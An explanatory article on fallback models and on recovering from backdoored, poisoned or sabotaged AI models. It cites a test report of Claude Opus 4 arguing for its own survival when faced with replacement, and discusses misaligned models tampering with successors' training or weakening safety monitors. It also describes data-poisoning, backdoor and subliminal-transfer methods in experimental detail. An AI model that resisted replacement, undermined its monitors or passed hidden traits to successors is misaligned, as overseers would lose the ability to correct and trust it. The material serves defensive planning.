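# Backup and fallback models for recovering from a compromised AI system or a sabotaged training run

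## What a fallback model is and what it is meant to repair

A fallback model is the AI model that takes over when a developer withdraws the one in service. Developers withdraw models for ordinary reasons, such as a bad update, but the harder case is a compromise, which is a secret or unauthorized change to a model, its training data, its training process or the software that serves it. After a compromise, the fallback model gives users a working model the same day. The developer also needs a restore point, the latest saved state that it believes predates the tampering, or it has to train a successor from scratch.

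The stand-in does not have to be closely related to the model it replaces, or even be an AI model. In *Deployment corrections*, an incident-response framework for AI companies, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggest that safety-critical customers could go back to a previous model (a rollback), conventional software or human operators. They also suggest that developers should settle the choice with those customers beforehand. The framework borrows from cybersecurity, where restoring a known good version is routine. It is much harder to know which version of a large AI model is good, because of how developers make these models.

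### How developers make and serve a model

A large language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts these numbers, example by example, to improve the model's outputs. A copy of the weights is a copy of the model, including anything an attacker has trained into it. Because this tampering is stored in the weights, engineers can't find and delete it as they could a malicious line of code.

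The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers collect and clean data, much of it from the public internet. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model with broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they make the base model usable by training it on chosen examples and rewarding it for the outputs they want. They then build a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Such systems usually also include a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

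After releasing a model, developers often improve it by fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, because this avoids repeating pre-training. Successive versions therefore often share the same pre-trained base. Rolling back from this month's version to last month's may undo a month of fine-tuning but leave the pre-training unchanged.

Most leading developers publish little about their training runs. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, the code and every intermediate checkpoint. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 chips. Pre-training and its follow-on stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took the other nine. Training a frontier model is a far larger project, but this split gives a sense of the relative time needed to repeat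 each part.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, and usually of the rest of the training state, saved at one moment of a run. Developers save checkpoints because hardware breaks. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, a figure cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the infrastructure company Lablup's study of a smaller, 504-chip cluster. When a run fails, it resumes from the last checkpoint. Frequent saving slows the run down, and infrequent saving means more work to redo after a failure. *Checkmate* (2025), a proposal for reducing the overhead of checkpointing, puts the waste for Llama 3 at over 300,000 chip-hours even at the best saving interval. Engineers designed checkpointing for accidents, which operators usually notice quickly.

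### Where a compromise can enter

How far back a developer must go depends on where the tampering took place. Changes to the software around the model are the easiest to undo. For example, someone who can edit the system prompt can alter the behaviour of a sound model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, adds that a malicious prompt could contain the phrase that activates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Restoring the authentic prompt repairs the service in that case, but the backdoor stays in the weights.

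An attacker can also target stored weights by training a poisoned copy separately and putting it in place of the real one. The training run itself is unharmed, so the developer needs only an authentic copy to reload. Cruder tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, makes the model's measured error jump. Developers routinely log that error at each checkpoint, and Banerjee and Aarne expect the jump to stand out.

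Poisoned training data do deeper damage. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs access inside the company, where they can study the data filters and write examples that pass them. A developer who traces the poison to this stage can return to the base model and repeat post-training, which took about nine days in the Olmo 3 run. Pre-training data are more exposed, since anyone can put text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a lone researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who got a backdoor into DeepSeek R1 through text in public code repositories. If the developer can work out when the model was first trained on the poisoned text, they can repair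 it by returning to an earlier pre-training checkpoint.

An attacker might instead tamper with the training code, adding bugs or inefficiencies that slow the developer down. Banerjee and Aarne exclude this from their analysis, though they call it quite plausible in an arms race between the United States and China. Clean data and an authentic copy of the final weights don't protect against this, because the fault is in the process that produced the weights.

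Training can also leave a model with aims that its developers did not intend, even if nobody has made an unauthorized change. The developer then has the same recovery problem but starts from a worse position, because there is no intrusion whose date could be established and there may be no checkpoint at which the aim was clearly absent.

### Sabotage, subversion and the people behind them

Banerjee and Aarne divide compromises by purpose. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more costly to run, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker's ends. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because capability tests and performance monitoring show the decline. That seems right for a large decline, but a small one could pass for a disappointing training run, since nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model should be. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt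 that states would spend heavily on sabotage yet, but they expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons.

The mildest form of subversion is a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking the model many sensitive questions. Backdoors are harder to find because they can stay inactive during testing. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance one party's interests across many situations, with or without a trigger. Backdoors and secret loyalties may be created by the same poisoning technique, but they differ in how capable the model is of pursuing the attacker's goals on its own.

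The choice of fallback depends on how the model was compromised. If the model has become worse, its replacement has to do better on the same tests. A backdoored model passes those tests, so a good score is weak evidence that the replacement is clean.

As for who would do it, Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker:

- **Nation-states** are the likeliest in their view, given their budgets, their skill and their past operations against weapons programmes and industrial control systems.
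- **Insiders** are moderately likely. The group includes employees whom a foreign service has recruited or who bear a grudge, and also executives, who can often override security controls.
- **Misaligned AI agents** are systems with unintended aims that might tamper with a successor's training to pass those aims on. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably lacked the ability and might soon have it, so the judgement needs revisiting with each new generation.
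- **Terrorist organizations** are moderately likely to try and less likely to succeed, because small budgets push them towards crude poisoning of public data.

Criminals after money are missing from the list because stealing the weights, or plain ransomware, pays better.

Recovery depends largely on what else the attacker could reach. Someone who planted text on the web has probably never accessed the developer's storage, but an engineer with access to the training cluster, or an AI agent that writes code there, may have been able to alter the checkpoints and logs needed for recovery.

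### Recovery time and recovery point

Information security has two standard measures for planning a recovery, and NIST, the US standards institute, defines both in its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can be unavailable before the effect on whatever depends on it becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the point in time before the disruption to which an organization can restore its data, and it depends on how much loss the organization can tolerate. Shortening the recovery time costs money, since a mirrored system that can take over at once is far more expensive than a tape in storage. For an AI developer, the recovery time is how long users go without service, and the recovery point determines how much training the developer has to throw away.

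In defining the recovery point, NIST assumes that an organization will restore its most recent backup. This makes sense in a guide whose strategies address availability (whether people can reach a system) more than integrity (whether someone has improperly changed it). The assumption also holds for a crashed training run, which resumes from the last checkpoint. A crash at a random moment loses, on average, half the training time between saves, or about one hour if the developer saves every two hours.

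With a compromise the most recent backup is probably the wrong one. Write $t_r$ for the restore point, $t_i$ for the moment of insertion and $t_d$ for the moment of discovery. The span of work that the developer loses is then

$$t_d - t_r = (t_d - t_i) + (t_i - t_r)$$

The gap between the last clean save and the tampering is $t_i - t_r$, and more frequent saving shrinks it. The detection delay is $t_d - t_i$, which the saving schedule does not affect. This delay is close to zero in a crash but can run to months in a compromise, and every checkpoint saved from the tainted run in the meantime may carry the fault. If the model is already in service, the lost work includes later updates and any newer models the developer built on it.

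Planners therefore face a conflict that an ordinary outage does not create. A recent model, loaded and ready to run, is better for switching quickly with little loss of quality, but an older model, though usually less capable, is safer if a compromise could go undetected for a long time.

### A coding model, nine months after release

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented case set in 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the credentials of engineers at an American AI company and use them to learn how its data filters work. They then flood public code repositories with text designed to pass those filters. The company's next coding model learns to insert subtle security flaws whenever it detects signs of American software, and the company's researchers discover this nine months later. The table shows the timeline of the case in months from release. All dates except the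 nine months are assumptions added here for illustration.

| Moment | Month | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | −5 | The poisoned text enters the pre-training data |
| Deployment | 0 | The company releases the model, and millions of engineers adopt it within weeks |
| Discovery | 9 | The company's researchers find the backdoor |
| Switch | 9, a day later | A fallback model takes over |
| Repair | 13 | A retrained model replaces the fallback |

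Given these dates, the detection delay is fourteen months, but users lose service for only a day. They then work with a weaker model for about four months while the company retrains from a point before month −5.

The company may find it hard to tell which earlier model is clean. Suppose it still has its previous coding model, whose training data predate the flood of poisoned text. The operatives had standing access to internal systems before they planted anything, and investigators may not be able to say when that access began. If it extended to stored weights, the company needs a copy from before the break-in, not just from before the poisoning. The older model may also share the fault for some other reason. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this by including, among their possible responses, withdrawing previous versions along with the current one when it is unclear whether going back would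 help. In one of their scenarios, a company shuts down a model that has hijacked other users' requests to gain computing power, and does not replace it with an earlier model until it has checked for the same behaviour. If the coding model's developer did the same, its customers would be left with conventional software and human programmers, in a scenario where AI writes roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies.

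Someone also has to decide to withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues want the authority to do so written down in advance, and in their hijacking scenario the head of the security team shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. But that model was visibly malfunctioning, with up to 30% of its answers unrelated to the question. The coding model works as well on the day of discovery as it did the day before. Withdrawing it disrupts millions of users because of a finding they cannot see for themselves, while leaving it in service until colleagues have checked the finding means more flawed code every hour.

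Switching to a fallback model doesn't fix the code the compromised model has already written. The flaws in the scenario resemble accidental programming mistakes, such as errors in login logic or memory handling, and occur at a normal rate for AI-written software. Nobody can separate the bad code from the good, so every system updated in those nine months is suspect. This probably includes the company's own training software, since AI developers also use their models to write code, and a retraining run on that software could go wrong again even with clean data. Banerjee and Aarne's scenario ends with government and industry rewriting years of infrastructure. If AI already writes nearly all new code, the fallback model would have to do much of that rewriting, and the company would first have to establish that the model is clean.

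## What can serve as the backup, and how it is stored

The company with the backdoored coding model could fall back to its previous release, to an earlier checkpoint of the same model, or to a smaller model. Its customers could switch to another developer's model, return to ordinary software, or have people do the work. The company could also shut the service down without replacing it. The table compares these options. Its entries are rough judgements, and the starting times assume that enough chips are free.

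| Candidate | Loss of ability | Time to start | Cost of keeping it ready | Evidence that it is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release | Usually small | Minutes if still in service, hours or days from storage | High in service, low in storage | A record of public use, old test results and known training dates |
| Earlier checkpoint of the same model | Small for a late one, very large for an early one | Days to weeks, because it needs more training and testing | Low | Little beyond its date |
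| Smaller model | Moderate, but large on hard tasks | Minutes if already in service | Moderate | Its own record of use, though it may have learned from the larger model |
| Another developer's model | Small on common tasks | Minutes if the customer has already integrated it, otherwise weeks | A contract and regular testing | A separate developer, but the customer can't inspect the weights |
| Ordinary software | Large | Minutes to hours if someone has maintained it | Maintenance | Engineers can read the code |
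| Human operators | Large in speed and volume, sometimes none in quality | Hours if trained staff are on call, otherwise months | Salaries and regular practice | People don't inherit a fault in the weights |
| No service | Total | Immediate | None | Nothing is running |

The previous release is usually the natural first choice. People have used it for months, which is good evidence against sabotage but weaker evidence against a backdoor that few users would ever trigger. The company can learn more from the model's training dates, provided that it recorded when it finished collecting the data.

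An earlier checkpoint is the backup most similar to the compromised model, but it often can't be deployed right away. A checkpoint from pre-training still needs post-training and testing before it can reliably follow instructions, so it is mainly useful as a point from which to resume training. A checkpoint from late in post-training could be deployed sooner, but it helps only if the developer saved it before the attack.

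Many developers already offer a smaller model alongside their largest one, and this model can serve as a backup that is already running if the larger one is compromised. However, developers often train the smaller model on the larger one's outputs, which can pass on unwanted traits as well as skills.

Customers can protect themselves by using models from several developers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government could buy models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that it still has the others' models if one company is compromised. Employees could also use one company's model to check another's work, which might shorten the detection delay. This approach assumes that the attacker reached only one company, but poisoned text on the public web could reach them all. Switching also takes preparation, because prompts and tools that work well with one model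 may work badly with another.

Engineers can read ordinary software, which is an advantage in a backup. In the coding case, the backup would need to be a version from before the compromised model's release, because the model may have written some of the later updates. Human operators need practice to stay competent at work they no longer do every day. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write fallback plans into their contracts or terms of use. They add that in some roles, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, a fallback could be riskier than limiting the AI's involvement in the first place.

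A developer can also withdraw the model from only some users. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, so the developer restricts the current model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else back to the previous generation. That makes sense when the danger comes from users. If the model itself is compromised, the developer should probably move the safety-critical customers back first, because a hospital or a power company has more to lose from a hidden backdoor than someone drafting emails.

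### Keeping old weights

Storing a model costs far less than keeping it in service. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one ordinary hard disk. Running a single copy at that precision takes at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a busy service runs many copies. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, describes dedicated computing hardware as appropriate for critical applications that need high availability and fast responses. An instant fallback requires a similar arrangement, which means paying for hardware that may sit idle.

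Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reflects this difference in cost. The company promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and all models in significant internal use, for at least as long as it exists. It calls this a small and low-cost first step. It still retires old models because the cost and complexity of offering them to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number.

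Anthropic's stated reasons for promising to keep its older models are to support users who value them and research on them, to reduce the risk that models act badly to avoid replacement, and, more speculatively, to protect the models' own welfare. Recovery from a compromise isn't among these reasons, but the promise still helps with recovery because it leaves the company with a series of older models to choose from. The promise doesn't cover intermediate checkpoints, which a developer would need to restart a damaged training run.

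A model can also stay partly in service. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and on request to customers who connect their own software. Some people can therefore switch to a model released in March 2024 without waiting for engineers to restore it. Anthropic makes no such commitment for its other models, so most of them would have to be restored from stored files.

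In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for others to take over the weights. A government agency that relies on one developer has reason to want this, since it could lose both the deployed model and the backup if the developer went bankrupt.

Cheap storage also makes it easier to have both a recent backup and a safe one. A developer can keep one recent model running for a quick switch and store a series of older ones on disk, reaching back further than the longest time a fault could plausibly stay undetected. If the recent model shares the fault, the developer can load an older one, though users will have to wait.

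### What to save besides the weights

To run a backup model, a developer needs its tokenizer and serving code as well as its weights. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and assigns each piece a number, so with the wrong tokenizer, the model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense. The serving code loads the weights onto chips and runs the model, and its version must work with the hardware available when the backup is needed. The developer should also save the system prompt that it tested with the model.

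Many services also have safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. An attacker can tamper with their weights too, so the developer needs clean copies. Restoring the old classifiers along with the old model may be unwise, because users may since have found ways around them that the newer classifiers block. The developer has to decide for each component whether to restore the old version or keep the new one, and then test the combination.

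An AI agent, which uses a model and tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps, has more parts to restore than a model alone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent into the model, its prompts, long-term memory and tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the rules that constrain the agent. A change to any of the other parts can alter the agent's behaviour even if the model's weights stay the same. An attacker who planted an instruction in the memory could therefore keep control after the developer restores authentic weights.

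Lonkar, an independent researcher, lists what a complete recovery package for an agent may include:

- the earlier configuration
- information about which memory formats it can use
- the versions of its tools and of the interfaces it calls
- feature flags, which are switches that turn functions on or off
- the routing state, which determines where requests go
- any migration steps needed to restore service

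The memory is likely to cause the most trouble after a compromise. Suppose the coding agent started saving its notes in a new format three months after release, and the older agent can't read them. Lonkar suggests either restoring a snapshot of the old memory or converting the notes back to the old format. A snapshot from just before the change loses the six months of notes written between then and the discovery of the backdoor. Converting the notes keeps them, along with anything the compromised agent wrote there, so the snapshot is safer if investigators don't yet know what the attacker did.

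Lonkar wants rollback to be a tested procedure, not an informal instruction to put back an old prompt. He also warns that restoring a configuration can't undo everything an agent has done in other systems, so he advises developers to identify irreversible actions in advance and restrict them more tightly. The paper didn't test this advice on a working agent. Its only experiment is a statistical simulation of how to accept or reject updates.

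The developer should store the model's test results too, along with the questions and scoring code that produced them. Part of Lonkar's mathematics shows why. Suppose a developer compares each new model with a reference model and replaces the reference from time to time. Write $Q(A)$ for the expected score of model $A$ on some ability, $A^{(0)}$ for the original reference and $K$ for the number of replacements. The developer tolerates a loss of $\rho_k$ at each replacement and a loss of $\epsilon_K$ between the latest reference and the current model. If every loss stays within its limit, then

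$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\left(\epsilon_K + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k\right)$$

If each comparison tolerates a two-point drop, a model could pass every time and still score twelve points below the original after five replacements. A saboteur could exploit this by removing a little ability with each version. Comparing the current model with the oldest stored reference would reveal the total loss, but only if the developer can still run the same test.

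### Protecting the copy

Developers can combine several protections for a stored copy, each of which proves something different.

The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the file's current hash matches the recorded one, the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. This works only if the record is genuine, because an attacker who replaces both the weights and the recorded hash will pass the check. Large models consist of many files, so software such as Sigstore's *model_signing* library computes a hash for each file, or for each piece of a large file, and lists the hashes in a manifest.

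A digital signature protects that list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The developer signs the list, or manifest, with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone checking a copy recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature with the matching public key. One signature can cover the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets, and it is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. In principle, a developer could add the system prompt and the safety classifiers to the same manifest, and the signature would then also show that these parts belong together.

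A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the keyholder signed, but not that the model was clean when it was signed. Maruseac and colleagues write that successful verification confirms a model as untampered and authentic, but it can only rule out tampering after signing. In the coding case, the company's engineers would have signed the backdoored model in good faith, and the signature would still be valid nine months later. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif likewise notes that Sigstore's signatures don't cover the origin of the training data.

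Signatures catch some tampering that performance tests would probably miss. Attackers can hide a malicious payload in a model's less important layers without much effect on accuracy, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, a group that sets standards for tracing the origin of digital content. If they do this after the model is signed, its hashes no longer match the signed ones.

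The OMS signing format works with a company's own certificate system, a bare key, or "keyless" signing tied to a verified identity, among other options. For recovery, the choice of method matters less than keeping signing rights away from anyone who can change the weights, because an intruder with both kinds of access can sign a poisoned model. A developer looking for a restore point also needs a reliable date for each signature, from a clock the attacker couldn't set.

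Hashes and signatures reveal changes to a file but can't prevent them or restore a deleted file. Write-once storage blocks changes and deletion once the data is written. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, and it would suit weights equally well. It shows that a file is the one originally stored, but that file could already have been poisoned.

The deployed model, and any agent that runs on it, should have only the access to this storage that its work requires. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when faced with replacement, and resorted to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other options. A model that behaved this way in deployment might damage the backup meant to replace it.

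Storing copies in separate locations protects against fires and attacks on a single site. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for training data, along with regular re-hashing of every copy. If the copies match, nobody has altered just one of them, but someone using an administrator account with access to every site could have altered them all. Extra copies also give thieves more places to steal the model from, so a developer worried about theft will want fewer copies than one worried about sabotage.

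Requiring several people to approve a model makes it harder for one insider to put a tampered one into service. Banerjee and Aarne want this for every deployment, along with an independent check that the model being deployed matches the approved checkpoint, and logs of who approved it, what testing was done and how the model should behave. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) similarly recommends that organizations give each account only the access it needs and divide sensitive duties between people. But the approvers may all have relied on the same reassuring test results, in which case a group could approve a backdoored model as easily as one person could.

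Finally, the servers may run a different model even if the stored copy is intact. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the model in service with its reference hash, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. Without that enforcement, an attacker who controls the server could make it report the expected hash. Developers often convert weights to a more compact format before serving them, which changes the hashes. The converted version then needs its own reference hash, and someone has to vouch for the conversion.

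This check works only on data that doesn't change. Weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest developing training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. They also consider recording the weights, data and random seeds at every step, but expect this to require too much storage. An agent's memory poses a similar problem because it changes with use. The developer can sign periodic snapshots, but anything the agent writes after one snapshot is unverified until the next.

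### Checking a backup before restoring it

Model signing is still new. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the OMS format, says that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle platform are adopting it. Most of this activity concerns models that one organization passes to another. OpenSSF's argument for signing is that the team that trains a model generally isn't the team that deploys it. This is also true within companies that never release their weights, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those companies sign their internal copies.

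NIST's framework specifies what an organization should achieve, but not how. It says an organization should create, protect, maintain and test its backups, and verify their integrity before restoring anything. Afterwards, the organization should verify the restored system and confirm that it is working normally. *RC.RP-03*, a page by the compliance vendor Cloudaware, describes the check before restoration as a search for file corruption, indicators of compromise and other integrity problems.

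Hashes can detect file corruption, but indicators of compromise are harder to find in a model. In ordinary software they might be known malware or an unfamiliar user account, and security teams have tools that search for both. Nobody has a scanner that can reliably find an unknown backdoor in a set of weights, so a developer could verify every hash and signature and still restore a poisoned model.

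The researchers who found the coding model's backdoor know that it responds to signs of American software, so they can give each stored model the same programming tasks with and without those signs and compare how many security flaws appear in the code. A model that shows the difference is unfit to serve as the fallback. Passing this test doesn't rule out other backdoors that the operatives may have planted.

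## Whether the backup shares the compromise

A fallback model is useful only if it wasn't also affected by whatever compromised the deployed model. When one fault disables both a main system and its backup, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure. The nuclear industry has used the beta-factor model, a simple formula, to estimate this risk since the 1970s.

Suppose each of two models has a probability $p$ of being compromised, and a share $\beta$ of compromises have a cause that reaches both. The probability that both models are compromised is then

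$$P(\text{both}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers two separate compromises that happen to coincide. With illustrative values of $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of a double compromise is about 0.0021, compared with 0.0001 for fully independent models. Common causes therefore make a double compromise about twenty times as likely.

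A developer about to switch already knows that the deployed model is compromised and wants to know the chance that the fallback is too. Dividing the chance of a double compromise by $p$ gives about 21%, against 1% for independent models. When $p$ is small, this result is close to $\beta$. Better security that cut $p$ to 0.001 for both models would make compromises much rarer, but the fallback would still be compromised about one time in five when it was needed. Adding a third model exposed to the same common causes would barely help, since the chance that all three are compromised is still 0.0020. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.02 would lower the chance of a double compromise to about 0.0003.

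The entries in this table are rough judgements. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for language models, and there are far too few known compromises to estimate it from. $\beta$ also depends on which two models are paired.

| Source of the compromise | Previous release | Smaller model from the same developer | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | Shared if the text was online before both training runs | Usually shared | Possible, since developers collect much of the same web |
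| Poisoned post-training data | Shared if the developer reused the data | Usually shared | Possible through a common supplier |
| Tampered training code or a hostile employee | Shared if the access began early enough | Usually shared | Unlikely unless the attacker reached both companies |
| A compromised model that helped to make the other | Shared if the older model was the origin | Shared if the larger model taught it | Possible if one developer trained on the other's outputs |

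### Common data, code and staff

Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning the public web a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker doesn't control whether the text survives filtering or ends up in the training set. Two developers with different filters may therefore keep different parts of the same poison. In the coding case, the operatives had studied one company's filters and designed their text to pass them, so a rival's filters might have stopped it. Customers can't count on this, because developers rarely publish how they filter.

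A smaller model trained on the same text may be less affected by any poisoned data in it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones. But small models can still be compromised, as the Anthropic experiment with 250 poisoned documents showed.

Several releases can share post-training data because developers have good reason to reuse examples that worked. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that outsiders could tamper with these data by coaxing a model into giving slanted answers and rating those answers "thumbs up". The slant could then reach every model trained on those ratings.

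The developer may not be able to filter out the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called phantom transfer. An AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked still failed to remove the poisoned examples. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up studies found subtle traces in the data that human readers and AI judges can often identify. Phantom transfer also works between unrelated models, so one poisoned dataset sold to two developers could compromise both developers' models.

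Nearly all of a company's models share the same training code and maintainers. An engineer who can change that code can affect every model later trained with it, and one who can also write to the archive can corrupt the older backups.

### Models that teach their successors

Developers now use existing models to write training examples and code, filter web text, label preferences and grade answers. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. A compromised model can therefore affect the next one in many ways. If the deployed model picked up its fault from the previous release, rolling back to that release restores the source of the problem.

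Filtering a compromised model's outputs doesn't necessarily stop a backup trained on them from sharing the compromise. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They used a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the model the teacher was based on, on the remaining lists without the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

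More dangerous traits passed to students the same way. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Although the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, but they reportedly started from the same initial weights. A developer's successive releases often share a base, so a fallback chosen from among them is more exposed to this kind of transfer than one with a different base.

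Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer an explanation of how numbers can carry a preference. For a prompt $x$ and a response $r$, they define a preference gap

$$G(x,r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{biased}}, x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid s_k, x)$$

Here $s_{\text{biased}}$ is the instruction to love owls and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are neutral instructions. The gap measures how much more likely the response is under the biased instruction than under the neutral ones. It can be positive or negative for a single list of numbers, but its average over the teacher's own responses equals the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the biased and neutral cases. This average is never negative, and it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's responses.

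A student with the same starting weights would assign the same probabilities, so each batch of lists tends to shift it slightly toward the instruction. Over many batches, these shifts can add up to a visible preference. A model with a different base assigns different probabilities, and in most of Liu and colleagues' tests the shifts did not add up.

The experiment used three families of open models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each teacher generated 40,000 lists, and each student trained on the 10,000 that should have affected it most. A Qwen student gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time after learning from a malicious Qwen teacher. With the same teacher, the rates were 0.4% for a Llama student and 0.2% for a Gemma student. The Llama result is weak evidence that a different base protects a model, because Llama students barely learned the trait from a Llama teacher either. The Gemma result is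 better evidence, because Gemma students gave malicious answers 8.2% of the time after learning from a Gemma teacher.

Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with its training prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, close to the 8.9% baseline.

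Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. On 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats, a student given full training named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest LoRA add-on named it 87% of the time. But other ways of restraining the training, such as penalizing large changes to the weights, also strengthened the transfer, and students given full training picked up the preference too when trained on orders of magnitude more data. Developers who train successors on very large amounts of model-written text therefore can't rely on full training to protect them.

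A secret loyalty is also more complex than a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method of prompting a teacher model worked clearly in only one of four models and failed to pass on the idea that AI is superior to humans. But a real attacker could do better by training the teacher instead of prompting it, and ordinary model-written text can convey a loyalty in many more ways than lists of numbers can.

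The experiment closest to what developers do in practice involves AI agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model to favour deleting things, then had it write plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion, such as reading files. They threw out every plan that mentioned deletion and trained student models on the rest. They then gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and recorded the first substantive action.

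| Student | Destructive first action before training | After training | Range over three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Llama model (8 billion parameters) | 1.2% | 35.5% | 8.8% to 59.8% |
| Smaller Llama model (3 billion) | 3.6% | 16.6% | 0% to 28.0% |
| Qwen model (7 billion) | 16.2% | 25.5% | 3.6% to 37.4% |

Part of the increase came from the training format, since a control student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions still chose a destructive one first in 6.9% of cases. When the students could investigate before acting, most of the format's effect disappeared, but the inherited habit remained. An AI auditor read all 1,200 plans and removed only one, and the habit didn't weaken.

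The result for the smaller Llama model is a warning to developers who plan to use smaller models trained on their larger model's outputs as fallbacks. The evidence for transfer to Qwen is weaker, because one of the three students ended up less destructive than the untrained model.

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a trigger phrase was present, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about backdoors, but the teacher itself responded to the trigger in only 18% to 64% of cases, depending on the training run, so students might still inherit a more reliable backdoor.

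### Weakened defences around the next model

A model can also affect its successor without supplying any training data. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing unintended aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review of that safety case. One concern it raises is "precursor pathways", in which a model in use today weakens the defences that the company will later rely on to contain a more capable one.

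The risk arises because the company uses AI to build and check the systems meant to constrain AI. A misaligned model that helps with this work could leave a gap in the monitoring or make a safety test slightly easier to pass. If reviewers trust its contributions, the change stays in place, and months later the company judges the next model by the weakened test. Even without a misaligned model, staff who hand over more and more of the work may stop understanding their safety systems well enough to notice when one has failed.

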